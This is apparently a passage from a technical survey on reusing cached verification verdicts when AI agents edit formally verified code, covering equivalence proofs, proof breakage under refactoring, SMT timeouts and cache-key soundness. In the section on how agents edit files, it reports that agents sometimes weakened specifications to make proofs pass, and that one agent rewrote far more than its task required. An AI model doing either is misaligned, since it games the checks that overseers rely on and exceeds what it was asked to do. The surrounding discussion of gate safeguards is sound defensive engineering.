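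An empty report from Pulse means only that it found no error on the paths it explored. Even the old analysis did not guarantee that a program was free of errors. Calcagno and colleagues proved it sound for a mathematical model of programs, but the model left out concurrency and dynamic dispatch, in which a program chooses at run time which method to call. By default, Infer also stops analysing any function that takes it longer than 120 seconds. A clean report is therefore a reason for a gate to go on to the next check, but the gate should not record it as "proved".

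CodeQL, GitHub's security analyser, turns source code into a database and runs queries on it, for example to find user input that reaches a sensitive operation. GitHub has introduced two ways to limit this work to the changes proposed in a pull request.

Diff-informed analysis looks for alerts only in lines that the pull request adds or changes. GitHub's *Incremental security analysis makes CodeQL up to 20% faster in pull requests* (2025) reported that it made scans up to 20 per cent faster. Four months later, GitHub's *Incremental security analysis with CodeQL is now available for all languages* (2025) reported gains for newly supported languages of about 5 per cent for C# and C/C++ and 20 per cent for Go, although some scans gained over 40 per cent. These figures compare scans of pull requests with scheduled scans of whole codebases. The typical gains were probably small because CodeQL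 still had to build a database of the entire codebase before running any queries.

CodeQL's overlay analysis reduces that part of the work by building a small database for the changed code and combining it with a cached one for the rest (GitHub, *Faster incremental analysis with CodeQL in pull requests*, 2026). It began in March 2026 with languages including Java, Python and JavaScript. In June, GitHub (2026) added C/C++ and Go and made incremental analysis available in the command-line tool. Measurements on more than 15,000 repositories showed significant speed-ups for short, medium and long scans.

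GitHub recommends using both methods for most pull requests. The cached database still contains the unchanged code, so queries can trace data through it. The line filter, however, omits any alert on an unchanged line, even if the pull request caused it. GitHub already hid such alerts in pull requests before incremental analysis, so its users see no difference. A gate that runs the command-line tool could report them by using the cached database without the line filter.

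### Proving that two versions agree

Infer and CodeQL look for particular kinds of error. Comparing the old and new versions of code can instead produce a proof, even if the code has no contract, because the old version serves as the specification.

Godlin and Strichman developed this idea for C programs in the late 2000s under the name regression verification. It tries to prove that an old function and its new version are partially equivalent, meaning that whenever both finish on the same input, they return the same output. Suppose an AI model tidies up a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n:

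```
old:  sum(n) = if n <= 0 then 0 else n + sum(n - 1)
new:  sum(n) = if n < 1  then 0 else sum(n - 1) + n
```

Regression verification replaces the recursive call in both versions with the same unknown function U, about which the solver knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs:

```
old:  if n <= 0 then 0 else n + U(n - 1)
new:  if n < 1  then 0 else U(n - 1) + n
```

An SMT solver can prove these two expressions equal for every whole number n. The general rule is

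If body(old) = body(new) whenever their recursive calls agree, then old and new are partially equivalent.

The rule is sound, even though it assumes agreement in order to prove agreement, because a call that finishes makes only finitely many further calls. The deepest calls make none, so their results agree without the assumption. Agreement at each level then proves agreement at the level above.

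The proof doesn't depend on what `sum` computes, so nobody has to supply a contract. Nobody has to supply a loop invariant either, because the method first turns loops into recursive functions. A missing loop invariant stalled verification of the array function's third revision.

The method works upwards through the call graph, as Infer does. Once it has proved two versions of a function equivalent, it replaces calls to either version with calls to the same unknown function. A caller whose own text hasn't changed is then trivially equivalent to its old version, so its old verdict still holds. This gives early cutoff without contracts. For example, when a function in Bianculli and colleagues' red-black tree program changed from a loop to recursion, an equivalence proof could in principle have preserved the verdicts on all the code that used it.

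An equivalence proof can fail even when the two versions are equivalent. If an edit replaces `square(x)` with `square(-x)`, the result is the same, but nothing constrains U, which stands in for `square`, to reflect this, so the solver may assign different values to U(x) and U(−x). The method can replace U with the body of `square` and try again, although this makes the formula larger. It also has to use a callee's body when comparing the callers if the callee's behaviour has changed.

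Equivalence preserves only part of the old verdict. If the old version of `sum` met its postcondition, any result the new version returns also meets it, but the new version might never finish. Godlin and Strichman treat termination as a separate question with its own proof rule. A gate that guarantees termination needs a new proof of it for the new version, and the same applies to properties other than the output, such as running time.

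For an AI agent, this method is most useful after a function has passed. The agent might then shorten the function, speed it up or rename its variables, and for these edits an equivalence proof can replace a new proof of the contract. In the array example, the first two corrections were each meant to change what the function did, so neither could have been proved equivalent to the previous revision.

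Researchers at the Technion, an Israeli university, describe abstract semantic differencing, which looks for the inputs on which two versions of a program give different outputs. An agent that meant only to tidy up a function could use such an input as a counterexample. A simpler comparison can also filter out harmless edits before any slow check begins. Infer 1.3.0 includes Semdiff, a tool for Python and Hack (Facebook's variant of PHP) that uses rewriting rules to recognise syntactic changes that don't affect meaning. A gate that skipped proofs based on Semdiff's result would rely on those rules being correct.

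### Reporting only new errors

Many edits are supposed to change a function's behaviour, and an analyser may then return the same warnings about old code after every edit. In 2014, Logozzo, Lahiri, Fähndrich and Blackshear proposed verification modulo versions, which reports only the errors that the old version can't account for. Suppose an agent adds one line to a function:

```
old:  u = find(id)
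      print(u.name)

new:  u = find(id)
      print(u.name)
      print(u.team.name)
```

An ordinary analyser warns in both versions that `u` may be null. Verification modulo versions first infers what the old version needed from its surroundings to run safely, which here is that `find` must not return null. It then assumes the same condition in the new version. This removes the old warning and leaves one new warning that `u.team` may be null.

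The guarantee from a clean report depends on the kind of condition the analyser assumes. A necessary condition holds in every situation where the old version runs without error. If the analyser assumes only necessary conditions and finds no errors in the new version, the new version is safe wherever the old one was, which Logozzo and colleagues call relative correctness. A sufficient condition rules out every error in the old version, but it may assume more than the old version needed. An error that remains in the new version under such a condition is a good candidate for a regression. A clean report guarantees less under a sufficient condition, because the extra assumptions may have hidden a new error.

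Relative correctness doesn't guarantee that the program is free of errors. If `find` does return null, both versions crash, and the analyser doesn't report it. A gate should therefore treat a clean result as "no worse than before". This weaker guarantee is still useful for a large program with many unexplained warnings.

Infer's comparison of reports is simpler and offers no such guarantee. Its recommended procedure analyses both branches and sorts the warnings into introduced, fixed and pre-existing. Distefano and colleagues explain that at Facebook, Infer matched warnings by a hash of the bug type and parts of the message that don't depend on the line number. Moving a function therefore doesn't make its old warnings look new, but Infer could in principle mistake a new bug for an old one with the same type and message.

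Both methods also depend on which old version the gate uses for comparison. Suppose an agent introduces an error in its third revision and doesn't fix it in the fourth. If the gate compares the fourth revision with the third, the error counts as old and disappears from the report. The gate should compare every revision with the last version it accepted. Infer's procedure does this by comparing the agent's branch with the main branch.

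### Proving a Rust refactoring safe

*Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (Britton, Pak and Potanin, January 2026) presents REM2.0, which applies equivalence proofs to one common edit. The edit moves a block of code out of a long function into a new one and replaces the block with a call. In Rust, this can break code that compiled before, because the compiler tracks which part of the program owns each value and how long references to it remain valid. REM2.0 chooses suitable parameters for the new function and repairs its signature where necessary.

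REM2.0 is fast partly because it stays loaded between edits, as the Lean servers do. It runs in the background on top of rust-analyzer, the standard Rust support program for editors, and reuses that program's model of the code. Each extraction takes a few milliseconds, down from about a second in the original prototype, and the user waits well under a quarter of a second in the editor.

The equivalence proof is optional. Two existing tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate the original and refactored code into functional programs that a proof assistant can handle. REM2.0 then generates a proof in Rocq that the two programs behave the same. In a test of 20 cases, it completed the proofs for those within the part of Rust that the tools support. The proofs take much longer than the extraction, so an agent might try several ways of dividing up a function and request a proof only for the version it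 will submit.

The range of supported code is the main limitation. REM2.0 can extract functions from asynchronous code and many kinds of generic code, but it only partially supports macros and very complex generics. The proof step covers a smaller part of the language, and Britton and colleagues applied it to selected examples, not whole codebases. For code the proof step doesn't cover, a successful extraction shows only that the new code compiles.

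An equivalence proof from REM2.0 would be valuable to a gate because even harmless refactorings can break an existing correctness proof. But Verus, for example, would not take the equivalence into account, so it would still require a contract for the new function and recheck the changed code. To reuse the old verdict, the gate itself would have to accept it together with the Rocq proof, and rely on Charon and Aeneas having translated both versions correctly.

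## Edits that force proofs to be redone

When an edit affects a proof, the gate has to check that proof again. If the old proof still works, nothing else is needed. If it fails, a person or an agent has to find a new one, which can take far longer than the check. The formula T = S + aF covers only a single check, not the time spent finding a new proof.

Suppose an edit to the hypothetical project takes 32 seconds to check with reuse and 620 without. If the affected proofs still pass, the gate accepts the revision after 32 seconds. If one proof fails and an agent needs six attempts to repair it, with a minute of model time for each, the repair takes 6 × (60 + 32) = 552 seconds, or about 9 minutes. Without reuse, it would take 6 × (60 + 620) = 4,080 seconds, or 68 minutes. Reuse saves more time when a proof breaks because every repair attempt has to be checked, but the revision still takes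 about 17 times as long to pass as one that breaks no proofs.

Four kinds of change cause most of the re-proving: a new contract or shared definition, a change to code details a proof relies on, an irrelevant edit that makes an SMT query time out, and an upgrade of the verifier.

### Changed contracts and shared definitions

Changing a function's contract alters the dependency checksums of its direct callers, so the gate rechecks those callers. A stronger postcondition usually leaves their proofs intact, but the function's own proof must then establish more. A weaker postcondition or a stronger precondition may break the callers' proofs.

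The largest body of evidence on AI agents comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). They used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system with a kernel of 6,657 lines. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq and took 102 days. The slowest part was changing existing specifications, because each change affected many files.

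One of their theorems covers what appears on the screen when a user types `echo hello world`. The agents began the proof with system call specifications that were too weak. They would attempt the proof, find a missing fact, strengthen a specification and try again. Each round took about an hour, and the rounds revealed problems one at a time.

Having other agents review a design before anyone proved it shortened this process. An agent had spent about two days revising its own design for one difficult part of the file system without success. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then passed the design between that agent and two reviewing agents about ten times in a few hours. Afterwards, the first agent completed the proofs in a single pass of about two hours.

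They also arranged the files to limit how far a change spreads. Each kernel function has one file for its specification, one for its machine instructions, one for its proof and one that links the proof to others. The proof file establishes a conditional statement:

If every function that F calls meets its specification, then F meets its own.

The linking file supplies the proofs for the called functions, so a new proof of one of them does not affect F's proof file, much as a new method body in Dafny does not affect the callers' verdicts. Rocq can also check all the proof files in parallel.

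### Proofs that depend on details of the code

The xv6 theorem is about the compiled kernel, so almost any change to the source moves addresses and alters instructions throughout the program. Even a function that nobody edited may need a new proof. For example, xv6 keeps its processes in an array whose entries take up 360 bytes each. To find an entry's index, the program divides its distance from the start of the array by 360. The compiler avoids this slow division by using 360 = 8 × 45. It shifts the distance right by three bits, which divides it by 8, and then multiplies by a constant M chosen so that

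45 × M = 1 (modulo 2⁶⁴).

The proof has to show that this gives the right index. If a programmer added one 8-byte field to each entry, each entry would grow to 368 bytes, which is 16 × 23. The compiler would then probably shift by four bits and multiply by a different constant, so the old proof would no longer match the code.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. For 25 of these updates, they could measure the time from the prompt requesting the update to the commit. The median was 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The times ranged from 2 minutes to 12.2 hours and totalled 39.5 hours, with a mean of 95 minutes. The slowest update accounted for 31 per cent of the total. In that update, a new check in the C code had changed a specification as well as most of the addresses.

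The typical update was short because scripts automated most of the mechanical work. The agents had written tools that regenerated the files of machine instructions and replaced outdated offsets throughout the proofs. They also made the proofs refer to addresses by name where possible. The 26 updates changed 1.54 million lines of generated files and 118,420 lines of specifications and proofs that agents had written.

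A full build of the finished development takes about 81 minutes on a machine with 24 virtual processors. The main proofs take 56 of those minutes, and listing the axioms behind the final theorem takes 17. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time, but this is hard to compare with the full build time because the study's totals omit gaps of more than five minutes between messages, and so may leave out a long build. The agents may also have rebuilt only the affected files, and earlier versions of the proof were smaller. A gate that required a build from scratch would add up to 81 minutes to each update. Listing the axioms presumably belongs to S, because it runs on the whole theorem even if only one proof has changed.

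A single file could take several minutes to compile, which slowed repairs when the broken step was near the end. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore built a tool that keeps a Rocq process open, rewinds it to the last point before the old and new files differ, and continues from there. Like Lean's snapshots, it helps most with edits late in a file.

To make the build faster, agents also replaced proof-search tactics with exact steps for each case. This may have made the proofs more fragile, since a search can adapt to small code changes that would break a fixed list of steps. The study did not measure this effect.

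### Proofs that fail after a harmless refactoring

In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (October 2026), Mandiga and Li measured how often a proof still works after a change that leaves the program's behaviour the same. Their benchmark, RefactorProof, starts from VERINA, a set of Lean programming tasks with specifications. A script that uses no model rewrites the implementation in one of five ways. Lean must then prove, in a separate file, that the old and new versions return the same result on every input. The script produced 458 variants that passed this test. Mandiga and Li then checked the original proof, unchanged, against each new version and the original specification.

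The simplest failures involve a helper function. In outline, one task changes like this:

```
old:    lastDigit n := n % 10
proof:  unfold lastDigit, then simplify

new:    helper n := n % 10
        lastDigit n := helper n
```

Unfolding `lastDigit` used to reveal the remainder operation, which Lean's simplifier can work with. Now it reveals only a call to `helper`, and the simplifier stops with the message that it made no progress.

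The proofs came from two kinds of source. VERINA's developers had written proofs for 46 of the easier tasks, and three AI provers with up to 32 billion parameters had each proved between 26 and 31 tasks. These are the percentages of variants on which the unchanged proof still passed, averaged over tasks:

| Change to the code | VERINA's proofs | The three AI provers |
|---|---|---|
| Give the result a temporary name | 100 | 100 |
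| Move the whole body into a helper | 2.2 | 10.0–25.0 |
| Move one branch into a helper | 18.2 | 20.0–25.0 |
| Swap operands, such as a + b to b + a | 18.2 | 54.5–60.6 |
| Invert a condition and swap its branches | 66.7 | 87.5–100 |
| All changes | 47.9 | 59.3–64.6 |

The overall figures are inflated because they include the temporary-name edit, which changes nothing of substance. Without that edit, proofs from VERINA still worked for 11.5 per cent of variants, and proofs from a prover still worked for 32.0 to 43.8 per cent.

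On the tasks that both had proved, the provers' proofs survived 15.6 to 20.3 percentage points more often than VERINA's. These comparisons cover only 21 to 25 short programs without recursion. VERINA's proofs were also meant to show that the tasks were solvable, not to withstand changes, and nearly all of them begin by unfolding the function.

The style of proof most likely to survive depended on the edit. Some proofs first state that the function equals its body and let Lean confirm this by computation. They survived on all six tasks where a branch or body moved into a helper, compared with 6 of 31 tasks for other proofs. But they survived on none of three tasks where the change altered the expression itself, whereas proofs that pass the function to the simplifier survived on 17 of 19. Mandiga and Li found these patterns after seeing the results, so the patterns are weak evidence for training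 a model to write in either style.

Many of the broken proofs needed only a small repair. In 139 cases where introducing a helper broke a proof, Mandiga and Li tried adding the helper's name to an existing step, such as changing `unfold lastDigit` to `unfold lastDigit helper`. This repaired 109 of them, 51 of VERINA's 54 and 58 of the provers' 85. A script can make such an edit instantly, so a gate could try it before using a model to generate a new proof. The sample included only proofs with a suitable step to edit, and the study did not cover larger refactorings, such as a new algorithm or data structure.

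A gate could also avoid the repair by using RefactorProof's equivalence proofs to carry over the old verdict, as in regression verification. Mandiga and Li excluded these proofs from the main test. Lean automatically proved equivalence for more than 99 per cent of the helper-function variants, on which the original proofs mostly failed. It did so for only 50 of the 122 variants with swapped operands, because many of the others involved recursive functions and needed induction.

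### SMT queries that time out after an irrelevant edit

An SMT-based verifier may fail to repeat a proof even when neither the code nor the contract has changed in any relevant way, a problem researchers call instability. The solver usually has far more quantified facts than it needs, and the order in which it tries them can depend on names and on the order of the formulas. An edit that changes either can slow the search so much that the solver reaches its time limit.

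The queries can be large even for small programs. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined a Verus function that finds the largest element of an array, like the one at the start of this account. With a faulty invariant, the function produced a 7,083-line query. Z3 returned "unknown" and produced a 3,130-line log.

Suppose each of the hypothetical project's 600 solver queries has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of timing out after an irrelevant change. A full run then fails 45 per cent of the time, while a run that sends only 12 queries and reuses the other verdicts fails about 1 per cent of the time. Caching therefore hides most of the instability until somebody starts a cold run, which may leave several old proofs undecided at once.

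In 2023, Zhou and colleagues introduced Mariposa, a tool for measuring instability. It changes a query in ways that can't affect the right answer, such as renaming symbols or reordering formulas, and tests whether the solver still succeeds. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) points out that classifying queries only as stable or unstable makes it hard to compare the instability of two sets of queries.

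An alternative is to score each run by its time and count a timeout as twice the limit, so a timeout with a 10-second limit scores 20. The spread of the scores then measures instability, but it makes slow queries look less stable than they are. A query that takes between 95 and 105 seconds has a larger spread than one that takes between 1 and 3 seconds, although its time varies by a much smaller proportion.

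More recent results from Mariposa concern Verus. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) tested the effect of making more facts available to every proof automatically. Instability rose slightly in most of the four projects but fell in one, Anvil. The paper also notes that Verus programs tend to be more stable than programs for comparable verifiers. An agent that makes a useful lemma available everywhere may therefore save itself some work now but slightly raise the risk of timeouts later.

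Several remedies exist:

- Context pruning, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes facts from a query that the proof is unlikely to need. It has the same aim as Axolocl's lists of axioms.
- Cazamariposas, a tool from 2025, identifies the quantified facts most likely to be causing the trouble and suggests repairs.
- *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) proposes rewriting each query into a standard form before the solver sees it.

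With perfect normalisation, renaming a variable would leave the solver query unchanged, so a cache could recognise the query and skip the solver. Normalisation would not help if an edit added an unrelated function whose definition ended up in the query, because the query would then contain more facts. Context pruning suits that case better. Replaying stored solver hints can also help, but only for a check that has passed before.

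These measurements use artificial changes. Nobody appears to have published how often ordinary edits, by programmers or by AI agents, cause an unrelated query to time out.

### Toolchain upgrades

The cache key includes the verifier's version, so a new version forces a full check even if every old proof still passes. Some proofs may fail because the language has changed or because a new solver searches in a different order.

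Such upgrades can be frequent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *KVERUS* that the developers of Asterinas, an operating-system kernel written in Rust, had to update the proofs of its verified memory manager for a new version of Verus eight times in six months. In a separate set of Verus benchmarks, a change to loop syntax meant revising more than 400 lines. Recent versions of Verus also require explicit termination arguments in places where older ones did not.

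Models trained on old examples add to the problem because they may keep writing proofs in the old syntax. Liu and colleagues give their agent a searchable copy of the current Verus documentation and, where the documentation lags, the developers' recent changes. They report that breaking updates reduced their system's success rate less than they reduced that of AutoVerus, an earlier system.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a similar problem with the formal description of the processor, on which their whole proof depends. They updated it three times. Two updates took 0.8 and 1.7 hours of agent time, and the third took 10.9 hours. The third fixed a bug in how the description records access to memory pages, but it also brought in other changes and required new proofs about page tables.

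In their most drastic change, an agent ported the entire development from Rocq to Lean. The Lean version had about half as many lines of proof and compiled about five times faster, partly because the agent simplified and optimised the proofs as it ported them. A laborious migration can therefore reduce F, the time for a full check, for every later revision.

In a gate, it helps to separate verifier upgrades from other edits. The old verifier can keep checking ordinary revisions from its cache while an agent repairs the proofs for the new one. If one revision changes both the code and the verifier, it is hard to tell which change broke a proof.

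### Giving an agent the old proof

Even if an old proof fails, an agent may be able to adapt it. Gloeckle and colleagues' system, WybeCoder, keeps such proofs available by naming every invariant and generating a fixed name for each proof obligation from its invariant's name. For example, the obligation to show that the loop preserves the invariant `h_count` is called `h_count.loop`.

In the array example, the model might name the two parts of its invariant `h_member` (the running maximum is one of the elements visited) and `h_bound` (none of them exceeds it). WybeCoder sends each obligation to a separate prover agent. If an agent concludes that its obligation can't be proved, it requests a change to the code or the invariants. WybeCoder makes the change, regenerates the obligations, and tries each old proof on the new obligation with the same name. A change to `h_bound` may leave the proof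 of `h_member.loop` intact.

Matching by name is safe here because WybeCoder carries over proofs rather than verdicts, and Lean checks each proof against the new obligation. If an obligation has changed so much that its old proof no longer works, Lean rejects the proof and a prover agent starts again. A cache that stored only "proved" under the name `h_member.loop` would be unsound, because the obligation can change while its name stays the same.

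Reusing proofs could save a lot of work on hard programs. WybeCoder launched 357 prover agents across three subroutines to verify Heapsort, and it would have needed more if it had discarded every finished proof after each code change. There seems to be no published figure for how many of the old proofs still passed.

*VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (Lwin, 2026) tests the use of old proofs more directly. VeriPy translates annotated Python functions into Dafny or Lean. Lwin took six functions with finished proofs and had a model write two updates for each. In each trial, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had up to three attempts to prove that the new version met its contract and behaved like the old one. For each update, Astra could see the old proof annotations and helper lemmas, where there were any, in two trials but not in two others, which made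 24 trials with this material and 24 without.

The agent completed 14 of 24 trials with the old proofs and 10 of 24 without them. All four extra successes involved one function, which standardises the names of Python packages. Its old proof happened to show how VeriPy represents regular expressions, which the agent needed to know to write any proof. When Lwin gave the relevant definitions to both groups, each completed all four trials on that function at the first attempt. The gap therefore seems to have come from information about the library, not from the old proof's reasoning.

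Old proofs may still have saved some attempts. In the ten pairs of trials where both groups succeeded, the agent needed 12 responses with the old proofs and 16 without. Only three of the ten pairs differed, too few to support a general estimate. All ten failures in the group with old proofs came from type-checking rules or gaps in VeriPy's translation, so better proofs would not have prevented them.

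If a model can find a new proof cheaply, saving the old one matters less. EXVERUS repairs Verus proofs by having a model write a small query that searches for a counterexample in the program's own variables. For the faulty invariant in the array function, it found an array of two −1s with a running maximum of 0. Yang and colleagues report an average cost of $0.04 per task. On programs they had obfuscated without changing their meaning, EXVERUS succeeded more than 73 per cent of the time, compared with less than 50 per cent for the best earlier system. These are mostly small, self-contained programs, so the results are weak evidence about proofs whose dependencies span a large project.

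### How agents edit files

People usually change a few lines of a file, whereas a model may write the whole file again to change one function. The effect on reuse depends on how the tool recognises unchanged work:

| Edit | File timestamp | Hash of the text | Hash of the syntax tree | Name of the obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the same text again | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Change comments or blank lines | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept |
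| Rename a local variable | Lost | Lost | Usually lost | Kept |
| Rename an invariant | Lost | Lost | Usually lost | Lost |
| Rewrite a loop but keep its invariants | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |

"Kept" means that the tool can reuse the verdict without checking again, except in the last column, where it means only that the old proof is available to try.

Rocq's Makefile relies on timestamps, so even saving an identical copy of a file triggers recompilation, whereas Boogie's checksums would stay the same. Lean's language server also reprocesses nearly the whole file if a model moves a function to the top.

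Lwin's experiments show that a text comparison can easily reject AI output over harmless changes. In an earlier run, VeriPy rejected any submission that altered the program's text outside the proof annotations. For two of the functions, the agent changed the number of blank lines in all 24 of its responses, so VeriPy rejected them before checking any proofs, even though the syntax trees were identical. Lwin then had the agent submit only proof edits, each attached to a numbered line. In the main experiment, all 80 submissions passed the test for unchanged source.

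Agents can also spread a change much further than the task requires. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to add a processor number to a basic definition, it began rewriting every specification and proof and never finished. Early in the project, when each function's specification and proof shared a file, agents would sometimes change the specification to make the proof easier. Moving them into separate files made it clearer what each agent was allowed to edit, which also protected the results that depended on the specifications.

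A gate can undo some unnecessary changes before checking its cache. It could parse the old and new files, find the declarations whose syntax trees match, and restore their old text and order where the language allows it. Renaming is harder to undo because a name may be part of the public interface. An agent can avoid that problem by keeping existing names unless the task requires new ones, and by doing any large renaming in a separate revision.

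Nobody appears to have measured how much these habits reduce reuse. Leino and Wüstholz recorded experts at work in an editor, and Celik and colleagues replayed revisions from existing projects. Neither study covers agents that rewrite whole files. A fair test would give the same tasks to agents that submit patches and agents that submit complete files, then compare the share of verdicts the gate could reuse. Gates that already serve agents could collect much of this data by logging, for each revision, which cache keys changed and whether the old proofs still passed.

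## When a cached verdict can be trusted

An edit that changes a cache key unnecessarily only delays the gate, but if an edit should change the key and doesn't, the gate may return an old "proved" for code the verifier has never checked.

Let x and y be two checks, each including everything the verifier reads, and let cold(x) be the verdict of a cold run on x. A cache is sound if

key(x) = key(y) implies cold(x) = cold(y).

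A cached verdict can be trusted if its cache key is a cryptographic hash of every input and the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same input. Two different inputs could in theory have the same hash, but this is too unlikely to matter in practice. The key can also leave out inputs that can't affect the verdict, which is why Boogie's checksums can omit comments.

### What the key has to cover

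Besides the source of the function or proof, a key needs at least five other things. Leaving out any of them can lead to a wrong acceptance:

| Left out of the key | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Contracts of called functions | An agent weakens a postcondition, and a caller that needs the stronger one keeps its verdict |
| Definitions used indirectly | An agent redefines a predicate that a contract mentions, and callers that relied on the old meaning keep their verdicts |
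| Library versions | An update changes what a library function returns for an empty list, and code that relied on the old result keeps its verdict |
| Verifier and solver versions | An upgrade fixes a bug that let the verifier accept a false claim, but the claim keeps its verdict |
| Options | A developer stores "proved" from a run without overflow checks, and a gate that requires those checks reuses it |

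A cached verdict also depends on the gate's rules. If a gate once allowed an extra axiom and later forbids it, the old acceptances no longer count. The gate can include its rules in the cache key, or it can store the axioms each proof uses and apply the current rules whenever it reuses the verdict.

ProofPatch, Che and colleagues' tool for tracking human reviews, includes library definitions in its keys by name only, because hashing all of Mathlib for every theorem would be slow. It adds a separate hash of the Lean version, the exact commit of every library, and the source of any other project files that the reviewed file imports. Names are enough for library definitions because a name and a commit together determine a definition's content.

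A key that covers too much causes unnecessary work. In an early version of ProofPatch, the separate hash covered every direct and indirect import, so two commits that only removed an import sent 88 reviews back to their reviewers. Che and colleagues reduced this number to zero by narrowing the hash and ignoring several differences that don't affect a statement's meaning.

### Incomplete keys in real tools

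Dafny can save a verified library as a .doo file, which other projects use without verifying it again. According to Dafny's manual, the file records the Dafny version and the options that affect soundness. The Dafny bug report *Enable safely using doo files that were verified against other doo files* points out that this isn't enough for safe use when one library depends on another.

Suppose library A has a function that returns 10, and library B uses the result as an index into an array of 16 items. Dafny verifies B against A. Somebody then builds a program with B and a different version of A, in which the function has the same type but returns 1,000. Dafny reports that everything verifies, although B now reads outside its array. The proposed fix is a checksum that ties B to the version of A it was verified against. The developers classed the problem as a bug that lets Dafny run incorrect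 programs, but gave it the priority "not yet".

SBV, a Haskell library for proving properties with SMT solvers, has an optional cache with a much narrower key. According to its source code on Hackage, Haskell's package archive, the key contains only a lemma's name and type. The type might show that the lemma is about one integer, but not what it claims about that integer. If a user proved a lemma and then, in the same session, changed its claim but kept its name and type, SBV would report the new lemma as proved without calling the solver.

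The files may also be out of date. In *Bug*, a thread on the support forum of the hosting platform Railway, a user reported that a build had used old source code from a cached snapshot even though the Git repository was correct. The report is unconfirmed. A gate can guard against this kind of error by hashing the files that the verifier reads instead of relying on the commit's identifier.

### Why a timeout is not a refutation

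A verifier with a time limit can return different verdicts on the same input in two cold runs. *Good TLAPS practices for reproducible verification of proofs* (Yavuz, 2023) describes this in TLAPS, the proof system for the specification language TLA+. Some proof obligations that had passed while Yavuz was writing the proofs failed when TLAPS ran again without its cache. The failures differed between machines and between runs on the same machine. Most failures took minutes to fix. Some obligations passed when Yavuz reran them individually, and others passed once the proof named a particular prover and time limit.

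Such verifiers need a weaker soundness condition. If the verifier has proved x, and y has the same key, a cold run on y may return "proved" or "undecided", but it must not return "refuted". The stored "proved" is still correct because a later slow run doesn't invalidate a proof the solver has already found.

A timeout, by contrast, shows only that one run did not finish within its limit. If a gate cached the timeout as a refutation, it would reject a correct function every time an agent resubmitted it, and the agent might start changing code that was already right. This would happen often with some workloads. When Milikic and colleagues gave 870 timed-out Lean proofs more time, Lean accepted more than half.

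A gate should store a timeout as "undecided", along with the time limit. It can reuse that result for requests with the same or a shorter limit, but a longer limit needs a new run. Xin and colleagues also treated timeouts as inconclusive, not as rejections, when they compared Lean checkers.

According to *Running TLAPS*, the TLA+ editor records one of five statuses for each combination of prover and obligation, so one prover's failure remains separate from the other provers' results. TLAPS's *Advanced options* explains how users can discard earlier results for a single proof step or a whole module, which is useful when a busy machine may have caused a stored failure.

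### Safeguards and what they cost

A stored "proved" has the same effect as a successful check, so anyone who can write to the cache can effectively approve code. Only the gate should be able to write to it. Agents can read the gate's stored verdicts and keep separate caches for their own attempts, but the gate then has to repeat each agent's last successful check. In the hypothetical project, this takes 12 seconds of checking per revision.

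A gate can also recheck a compiled Lean proof without elaborating it again. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes lean4checker, which reads the stored proofs and rechecks them with the kernel. It can catch bugs in how Lean handles parallel checking or imports, and the manual recommends running it in continuous integration. Lean has included the tool since version 4.28, as leanchecker.

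The tool can either check selected files and assume the rest are correct, or recheck everything a file depends on. The full recheck runs on a single thread and may be much slower, according to a copy of the tool's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

Because lean4checker uses Lean's own kernel, it can't reveal a bug in that kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a separate checker, written in Lean, that can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the original kernel. Comparator, the strict checker that took a median of 95.7 seconds in Xin and colleagues' tests, can also use a second kernel, nanoda, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

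These tools can't check proofs that rely on running compiled code, because Lean accepts the result of that code without a proof that the kernel can replay. A gate that requires independent checking therefore has to reject such proofs. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends Comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox and compares its statement with a trusted copy.

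Most SMT-based verifiers store a verdict but no proof that a kernel could check. With Dafny, for example, the usual way to check a stored verdict is to run the solver again. TLAPS is a partial exception because it can have Isabelle check proofs found by Zenon, one of its provers.

A regular cold run checks the cache as a whole. If the hypothetical project receives 200 revisions a day, checking each from scratch takes 34 hours of machine time. Reusing verdicts takes just under 2 hours if all the edits are small, and a nightly cold run adds about 10 minutes. But a wrong verdict can go unnoticed until the nightly run, and agents may build on it in the meantime. A cold run before each release keeps such an error out of the released version.

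| Safeguard | Time it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the gate writes to the cache | 12 s of checking per revision | The key may be incomplete |
| Lean's kernel rechecks compiled proofs | About 9 processor-minutes for all of Mathlib | The kernel may have a bug, or a compiled file may not match its source |
| A second kernel rechecks them | 20–50 per cent more than Lean's kernel takes | Both kernels may have the same bug |
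| Cold run every night | 620 s, usually while nobody is waiting | Wrong verdicts may last until the run |
| Cold run before every merge | 620 s of waiting | The verifier may have a bug |

The figure of 9 minutes is a rough estimate. It is the 3.6 processor-hours of Mathlib's full build in 2026 multiplied by the kernel's 4 per cent share of build time in 2023, and it excludes the time to load files. If it is roughly right, rechecking every proof takes far less processor time than rebuilding the library.

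If a cold run refutes something that the cache lists as proved, the key is probably incomplete, and the gate should stop using the cache until somebody finds the missing input. If the cold run ends without a verdict, the cause is more likely an unstable query, and the gate should first retry it with more time. The gate also has to make sure that its cold runs reuse no cached results. A fresh checkout of a Lean project usually downloads Mathlib already compiled, so it still relies on Mathlib's cache.

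### When the proof is valid but the claim has changed

Even a cold run can't check whether a theorem still expresses what people wanted to prove. If an agent changes a definition and every proof still passes, the gate will correctly report that the new theorem is true, but the theorem may no longer cover the original requirement.

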